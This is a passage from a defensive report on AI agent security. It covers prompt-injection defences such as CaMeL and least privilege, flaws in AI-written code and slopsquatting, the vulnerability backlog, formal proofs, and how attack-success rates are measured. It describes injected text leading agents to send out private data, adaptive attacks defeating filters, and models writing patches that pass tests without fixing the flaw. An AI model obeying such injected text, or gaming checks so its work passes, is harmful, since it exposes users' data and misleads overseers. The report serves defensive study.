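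Filters inspect text before the model reads it. Some block messages that look like attacks, while others try to remove the instructions and keep the rest. Both kinds work best against crude attacks. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI has found that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes an email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It worked in half of its tests. To catch such an email, a filter would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context. In Maria's case, it would need to know whether she had agreed to send someone a tax return.

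User confirmation brings in a person who may know whether an action is legitimate. ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url, which checks whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Showing the data is important because Maria will recognise a client's tax return, but she has little information to judge by if she is only asked whether to open a link.

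Users can also reduce the risk. OpenAI recommends giving an agent specific instructions rather than broad ones, such as to review all email and take whatever action is needed, because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. It also advises letting the agent browse while logged out whenever the task allows. These habits take little effort, but a company can't count on every employee to follow them.

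### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege works even when the model has been fooled. LiteLLM's coding agents lacked this protection, so a successful injection could have given an attacker all the permissions of the owner's token. David C recommends assuming that an attacker can directly use any tool the model can, and asking what the worst result would be.

The NCSC article also includes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger can send Maria a message but can't search her mailbox, so while the assistant is handling the stranger's email, it should only be able to show Maria a summary. If she then wants to reply using her files, she can start a new session, as long as it doesn't include the stranger's text.

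OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker. The employer expects some customers to lie and some staff to believe them, so separate software caps the refunds each employee can give. The furniture shop's refund limit follows the same reasoning. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the agent's position would need, and build those.

For an agent that runs programs, the limits include a sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer) and controls on which outside addresses it can contact. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it had put most of its engineering effort into this kind of containment, and that many of its most surprising security failures had occurred there. The failures it disclosed included data leaving through approved internet addresses, according to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*. An approved address is safe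 only if an attacker can't also use it to collect data.

Companies still lack good ways to manage these permissions across many agents and tools. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third among all AI security priorities. They want detailed permissions that companies can govern by policy and auditors can check.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

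Maria's assistant is vulnerable because the same model reads a stranger's email and decides what to do next. Willison proposed in 2023 that developers split these jobs between two models. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed this idea in CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose Maria asks the assistant to send her colleague Ben the meeting time that a client, Northgate, has proposed.

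1. A planning model reads Maria's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that finds Northgate's latest message, extracts a time, looks up Ben's address in her contacts and sends him the time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter gives Northgate's message to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model extracts the time, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
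4. The interpreter labels the time with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything derived from the time keeps these labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies, which are rules that allow or refuse the call. For example, a policy could forbid sending mail to an address that came from an outside message.

If Northgate's message contains an instruction to forward tax returns, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But the model can't send anything, and the program has no step that accesses the returns, so the attacker can only change the extracted time.

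A wrong time or bank account number can still do harm. *Agent Data Injection Attacks* tested CaMeL against planted false data instead of planted instructions. With normal policies, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded with strict policies, which also track how a value affects the path a program takes. But strict policies are hard to write for real work. In Maria's case, a rule based on who may read a message could stop the assistant from sending the time to Ben, because Northgate had written only to her.

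CaMeL also rules out some useful requests. Maria can't ask the assistant to carry out whatever instructions are in Northgate's email, because the steps would depend on the email's contents, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's results in advance.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 112 multi-step professional tasks and ran each team with five different models. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. The researchers had switched off the policies in step 5, so a company that uses them may see a larger drop.

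### What researchers improved in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness in CaMeL when agents work together. They asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which sent messages. An attacker's text in the database was included with the summary and so became part of those instructions. The third agent's planning model then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker, even though every agent was running CaMeL correctly. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, any such team has this weakness if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data.

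The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, resembles a parameterised query. One agent sends another an instruction and a separate set of named values. Only the instruction reaches the receiving agent's planning model, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack in the tests succeeded against this version. It reduced the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Developers who use the strongest models may therefore find the reduction acceptable for sensitive work.

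CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a long task may fail near the end. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, does some of the checks earlier by examining the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring a manager's approval before a computer is disconnected. If the program could break a rule, CaMeLoT describes how, and the planning model tries again. The check is cautious and will sometimes reject a safe program.

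Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally decide each click after looking at the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for everything the screen might show. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also use a misleading screen to steer the agent from one planned branch to another, for example towards a malicious website. In both this design and Multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can't add a new step, but it can influence which planned steps the agent takes.

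*CARI* (2026) gives an overview of other designs that use parts of the same approach. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity label data and restrict where it can go, Progent lets developers program an agent's permissions, and IsolateGPT isolates untrusted extensions from one another. A developer who can't accept CaMeL's drawbacks could adopt one of these measures alone, but the protection would be narrower.

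### Can developers solve the problem or only contain it?

The leading developers agree that prompt injection is unsolved, but differ in what they expect. Meta calls it a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models, but offers the Rule of Two as a temporary measure until research makes reliable detection possible. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. It still hopes that people will one day trust an agent as they would a careful colleague. Anthropic described injection in November 2025 as "far from a solved problem", and aims for agents that can do valuable work without significant risk from injection.

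Critics think developers have been too hopeful about fixing prompt injection. The security blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (mbgsec, 2025) welcomed Meta's blunt wording and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still maintained that injection could be fixed. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, was still calling it an "unresolved problem".

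Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person does, though it adds that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. That would be a great improvement, but it would be less reliable than parameterised queries, which stop SQL injection however often the attacker tries. If a model resisted 999 out of every 1,000 hostile emails, an attacker who wrote to 50,000 users would still succeed against about 50 of them, and could reword the email and try again.

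CaMeL offers that kind of guarantee for the application, not the model. It prevents a stranger's text from adding actions, even if the model is still as easy to fool. It doesn't prevent false data from causing harm, and it makes the assistant less useful. For now, the evidence favours containment wherever an agent handles private data or money, with training and filters to reduce the number of attacks that reach it.

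David C fears that companies will learn this slowly. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protection. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now adding language models to existing products in much the same way. Limiting an assistant's permissions is easier before customers depend on them.

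## Checking AI-written code and repairing the flaws AI finds

The limits that contain an agent are ordinary software, and AI models increasingly write that software. If the code that checks a customer's login has a flaw, the limit fails however well the team designed it. AI models also find flaws in existing software faster than people can repair them.

### How secure AI-written code is

A program can work for every honest user and still let an attacker in, so a useful test has to check both function and security. In BaxBench, an academic benchmark from 2025, a model writes the server-side part of a web application, which handles accounts, files and data. Its 392 tasks combine 28 kinds of application with 14 programming frameworks in six languages, according to *MACGen* (2026). The test program builds each application, runs it in a sandbox and sends it real requests, as *Activating Latent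 Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes. It then attacks the application. A solution counts as correct and secure only if it passes the functional tests and no attack succeeds.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports results from October 2026 for 28 applications that a model wrote in one Python framework, with no reminder about security. Of these, 26 worked, but only 17 were also secure, so attacks succeeded against nine of the working applications, or about a third.

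In another run, a coding agent received security requirements for the task and produced 19 working applications, 16 of which were secure. The share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 84%, but the number of secure, working applications hardly changed. This run also used a different framework, and the security tests did not finish for ten of its applications, so the requirements may not explain the whole difference.

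Naming the right risks in the prompt seems to help. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge* tested a method called BRACE, which adds relevant entries from CWE, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. With Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model, 94% of C++ answers were safe, compared with 14% when the entries were random. For Python, the figures were 91% and 40%. On BaxBench, BRACE made applications more secure, but slightly fewer of them worked.

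BaxBench scores don't clearly show whether newer models write safer code. *SecPI* (2026) found that reasoning models, which are otherwise good at programming, score very low on the benchmark. One possible reason is its unusual format, in which a model has to write a whole application in a single answer from a formal description. A better score may therefore partly reflect practice with the format. Researchers can now replace old tasks more easily because *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) automates the creation of such benchmarks.

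BaxBench also has no score for human programmers, so it can't show whether people write safer code than models do. Human-written code can have serious flaws too, and Anthropic's models have found some in Linux, FreeBSD and the encryption library OpenSSL, all of which experienced programmers have maintained for decades. But these discoveries don't provide a rate of flaws to compare with the BaxBench results.

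### Invented package names

Models sometimes write code that depends on a package that doesn't exist. The invented name usually sounds plausible, like "sklearn-ai" or "pyyamlplus". An attacker can ask popular models for code, note the names they invent and register one on a public site such as PyPI. Any programmer or agent that then installs the package runs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

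The attack is practical because models invent the same package names repeatedly. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 Python and JavaScript code samples from five leading models and looked up every package on the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to invented packages, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the samples contained at least one. At those rates, a team that asks for code 200 times a day would get four to seven answers with an invented package.

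All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registers one of these could reach users of any of the five. At least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware, and someone registered another with malware after Churilov's test. The leading models of 2026 invent packages about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did, although models with published weights have improved and now do about as well as the rest.

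Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have created it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a programmer's own computer. A classifier flagged 179 of 823 package mentions as suspicious. About half of those were missing from PyPI, and the rest existed but had odd descriptions or histories. The most frequent was "pil", the name programmers use in code for a well-known image library whose package is called Pillow. Some of the flagged packages may be harmless.

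A safer rule is to let an agent install only packages that a person has already approved. The waiting period for updates, described earlier, gives less protection here because an attacker can register a package name and wait until it is old enough to pass.

### More flaws, and more attacks

AI models have become much better at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports both counts and says VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching.

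VulnCheck says attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws and that this share has stayed stable. At that rate, doubling the total from 48,150 to 100,222 also doubles the number of exploited flaws to defend against, from about 670 to about 1,400.

Other counts show a smaller increase in exploited flaws:

- Cisco's security researchers at Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
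- Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, as reported by Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. That is an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

The lists use different standards of proof, which probably explains much of the disagreement. All of them point to more exploited flaws than before, but only VulnCheck's stable share implies that the number of exploited flaws has grown as fast as the number of published flaws.

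Dangerous flaws have become much harder to pick out, as Microsoft's monthly updates show. Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month until June 2026. In October it published 1,415, and attackers had already exploited one of the flaws described. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the world's old code. Until then, each published fix carries a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the code to find the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI mainly for this, and less to discover unknown flaws.

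### Reported and repaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger

The best public record of the repair backlog comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Its public ledger holds a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash.

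Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The ledger lists fewer repairs. Of its 7,349 entries, 1,654 are duplicates and 419 are withdrawn. Anthropic lists 217 of the remaining 5,276 as fixed and 4,866 as reported but not fixed, and has yet to report the other 193, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The totals differ, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), because the total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, and only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger.

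Maintainers have therefore repaired about 12% of the reported flaws by the higher figure, or 4% by the lower. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%, according to a copy of its page that Openwall (2026) preserved. By the higher figure, the repaired share has since doubled, but reported flaws without a known patch have tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Even a patched flaw remains dangerous for anyone who hasn't installed the new version.

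VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this record a "staggering failure". In the two months to November, Anthropic's count of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000, but the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by only 15. VulnCheck attributed 442 of the year's CVE entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total, and knew of attacks on two of them. It also questioned Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, given the number of duplicates and withdrawals.

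Anthropic did not respond to Poireault before the article came out, but it answers part of the criticism on its own pages. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the 94.2% covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and that it includes known bugs and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. The figure therefore measures whether the bugs are real and has little bearing on how much they matter. It also leaves out the 83% of findings that no firm has reviewed. In October, Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked" by the number of people available to check findings.

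VulnCheck's use of the 217 figure makes the repair record look worse than it is. The public ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, assessed 25 of 34 such reports. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals in November, after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

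Careful checking reduces this burden but limits how much anyone can report. KIberblick runs its own small AI search and verifies every finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick has an interest in making its method look good, just as VulnCheck has an interest in selling its data. It is also far easier to follow up on 15 projects than on 680.

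### A procedure for a development team

A team can't clear its backlog simply by asking a model to write the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't fix the cause. Six difficult flaws can't represent everyday repairs, and stronger models have come out since, but reviewers should look for these kinds of failure.

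**Review by risk.** The team should decide in advance which code needs a close reading by someone who knows it well, such as code that checks logins, handles payments, opens files from strangers or controls an agent's permissions. A change to a button's colour needs only a quick look. Without such a rule, reviewers spread their attention evenly over more code than they can read.

**Tests should cover attacks as well as functions.** The nine insecure applications in the BaxBench run all passed their functional tests. Teams should therefore also test requests that an honest user would never send, such as a request for another customer's order. When repairing a flaw, the team should first reproduce the attack, confirm that the repair stops it, and then try other routes to the same flaw. It should also rerun the older tests to check whether the repair has broken anything else.

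**Teams should limit what a coding agent can change.** The agent should work on a separate copy of the code and propose changes for a person to accept. It should not be able to edit the tests used to check its work, the list of approved packages, the release settings or the rules on who may approve a change. The team should enforce these limits through the agent's account permissions, not its prompt.

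*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends ranking flaws by known exploitation, exposure and harm to the business, because severity scores alone aren't enough. A severity score rates how bad a flaw could be in general and doesn't account for where a particular company uses the software. Scores can also be inflated. According to an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

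The furniture shop from the first section might face the following list, with invented scores out of 10.

| Flaw | Score | Can strangers reach it? | Known attacks? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package that opens customers' photographs | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Repair today |
| Library in the chat software | 8.1 | Yes | No | Repair this week |
| Old test program that nobody uses | 9.1 | No | No | Delete it |
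| Label-printing tool in the warehouse | 9.8 | No | No | Repair in the next regular update |

If the shop sorted the list by score, it would repair the photograph package last, even though criminals are already exploiting its flaw. The chat library comes second because attackers could soon work out how to exploit it from the published fix. The ranking can change overnight, so someone has to compare the list with CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws at least once a day.

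### Proving that code can't crash

Repairing flaws one at a time can't show that none remain. Ordinary tests can't show it either, because they try only some of the possible inputs. Fuzzing, a common testing method, feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. A formal proof uses mathematics to cover every input within a stated range, and a separate program checks each step. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, so few projects attempted them.

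Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that covered 123 open-source libraries. The project started with fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software. Each test is a small program that passes an input to part of a library. Claude turned the tests into exact mathematical statements, then proved them for the compiled code, the instructions a chip carries out. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in the language of the proof checker Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them, because Rocq rejects any proof with a faulty step.

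The project proved that 239 test programs exit normally on any input of up to 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee holds within a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of chip. During the project, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

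The proofs leave a great deal open:

- They do not cover the parts of a library that the tests never call, or larger inputs.
- They do not apply to the same library compiled for the x86 chips in most servers and office computers.
- They do not in general show that a library gives the right answer. A login check that accepts every password exits normally and would satisfy the no-crash statement.
- Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof covers the repaired version, and users of the old one still have the bug.

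Researchers have started to close some of these gaps. The Anthropic project went further with one component, proving that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published specification. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. It covers one program, and x86 chips are harder to model than RISC-V.

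A correct proof can also rest on a wrong assumption. The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct with Lean, another proof checker. The fuzzer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program ran on, which the proof assumed was correct. Proofs about compiled code reduce this problem because they don't rely on a bug-free compiler, but they still depend on an accurate model of the chip and the operating system.

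Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the difficult part. A buyer who hears that a product is "formally verified" should therefore ask for the exact statement that was proved, the version of the code and the list of assumptions. For a team with limited time, the best candidates for proof are small components that read files or messages from strangers, because "this never crashes or corrupts memory" is easy to state precisely and rules out many of the flaws that attackers use. "This assistant never gives away money it shouldn't" is much harder to state, and the team still needs tests, reviews and a refund limit for that.

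## Testing defences and reading attack-success figures

Developers test a defence against prompt injection by attacking it, and they usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. Anthropic's published rates for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, range from 0% to 78.6% depending on the setting and the number of tries. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

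### How to run a test

Suppose a developer has added a filter for hostile email to the assistant that Maria, the accountant, uses. The tester first chooses the attacker's goal. It has to be specific enough to check, such as making the assistant send a client's tax return to an outside address.

The tester then decides what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, those who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible output, and those who see only the output. By convention, security testers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret leaks. Finally, the tester decides how many tries the attacker gets.

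After running the attack and counting the successes, the tester gives the assistant ordinary tasks. If it completes 180 of 200 without the filter and 162 with it, the filter has reduced the useful work done by a tenth. Without this second count, a filter that deleted every message would look perfect. The test protocol proposed in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also measures how often the system asks the user for approval and how much the defence slows it down.

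Software can check whether an attack got an email sent, but deciding whether an attack achieved other goals requires judgement. Many testers leave that judgement to another model, which an attack can also fool, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. After a researcher claimed to have broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek.

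### Where the attacks come from

The easiest way to get an attack-success figure is to run a fixed test set. AgentDojo, a widely used academic one, has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Anyone can rerun it on a new version of a product to see whether protection has got worse. But developers can train on it, and a real attacker who fails with an old attack will write a new one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed attacks in such sets had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025.

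Human red teams are people whom a developer hires or invites to attack a system. They find tricks that nobody has listed, but they are expensive and vary in skill. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants. In a selected group of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in all of them, an automated attack in 69%, and a fixed attack in none. Hundreds of people had a chance at each scenario, so this doesn't show that a typical person does better than the automated attack.

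In automated search, a program (usually another language model) tries an attack, checks the result and revises it. The program can make thousands of attempts on every new version of the system. A failed search shows only that this attacker failed, and a stronger model may succeed.

A company can also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report a working attack on its product. A valid report proves there is a flaw in the product customers use, including its surrounding software. A bounty can't provide a success rate because people rarely report failed attacks. If few reports come in, the product may be strong, or the rewards may be too small to attract skilled attackers.

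### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's safety rules.

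Most of the defences had looked almost perfect in their original tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers, and Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, as few as 1% succeeded.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Adaptive success rate |
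|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known injections | 96% |
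| Protect AI Detector | Filters text with a trained classifier | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a trained classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a trained classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

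The attack on the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program had no information about the defence, and 95% when it had details of the design. Many injections got past the filters because they looked like ordinary office messages, and stricter filters would have blocked more legitimate text.

Readers can't use the percentages to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test and chose the attack they thought most likely to break it. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in tests of the filters, the filter's confidence score after each try. A stranger writing to Maria couldn't see that score. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often criminals do so.

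### Follow-ups in 2026

Later tests also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though some found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful attack of each type on a range of defences. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

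Some researchers now attack their own defences before publishing them. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document. An attack written with full knowledge of the filter succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of questions and 23.20% on another. The model still answered 85% and 65% of the questions correctly, the best results of any defence compared. However, this was a single attack designed by the filter's own inventors, a less demanding test than a search that keeps revising its attack.

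*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a check in the application's code that inspected each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works best when it can be programmed with exactly what to block, so it would suit Maria's mailbox less well.

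In the hardest recent test, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 16 attacking agents, working together, up to 320 tries in total at each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attackers try to make it record a blood-pressure reading. The researchers chose harmless goals so that a model couldn't resist simply by recognising that an action was dangerous. They switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every try.

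| Model under attack | Weakest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 150 tries | Strongest attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The weakest attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash and the strongest was Gemini 4 Argon, which was also tested against itself. A tester who had used only the weakest attacker would have reported a perfect score for Gemini 4 Argon. Models that were better at exploiting software flaws also tended to be better at injection, so today's good results may not hold against the next generation of attackers.

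Designs such as CaMeL restrict what an agent can do, whatever the model decides. It is less clear how they would fare against equally strong attackers, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* argued in June 2026 that nobody knew. Developers will have good reason to trust these designs more than trained models and filters if they withstand such attacks, but if they fail, researchers will have again relied on weak tests.

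### From one try to many

A low success rate per try can still leave a high risk, because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300.

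A test with no successful attacks also leaves some risk. If the true success rate were 1%, 300 independent tries would all fail 4.9% of the time. A tester who sees no successes in 300 tries can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tries, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries. Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score over 100 scenarios, but by the same rule, even the weakest attacker might break up to 3% of similar scenarios.

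These calculations assume that the result of one try doesn't help predict the next, which is often false because, for example, some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose the average success rate per try is 1%. If every scenario has that same rate, attackers will break about 63% of scenarios within 100 tries each. If attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never succeed in the rest, attackers will break only 1%.

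Claude Opus 4.6 fell between these extremes when it operated a computer through a graphical interface. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's figures, reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, an attacker would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and would almost certainly have succeeded within 200. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

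Learning has the opposite effect. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, the strongest attacker broke 13 of Gemini 4 Argon's 100 scenarios in the first 150 tries. It then broke 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170, whereas a constant success rate would have produced about 13. The attacker's agents probably learned from their failures and from each other's notes. In another experiment, the same attacker started with no list of successful strategies. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted it in 35% of scenarios, but in only 5% when the attacker could record what worked and use it in later scenarios.

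Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 different attacks and only one works, on 70% of attempts. The average success rate is 0.07%, but an attacker who knows the one that works will succeed 70% of the time. This may explain the different results for Claude Code, described earlier, from an outside evaluation and a security blog. Both can be correct if the evaluators never tried the blog's attack.

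### Injection figures in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives two very different figures for indirect injection.

The first comes from Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI agents. It tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

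In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual queries, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced it because the company's latest models had already mastered the common tests. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may resist these attacks better than unfamiliar ones. A 0.21% failure rate per query would mean a 3.1% chance of at least one failure in 15 independent tries, still well below Gray Swan's 8.5%.

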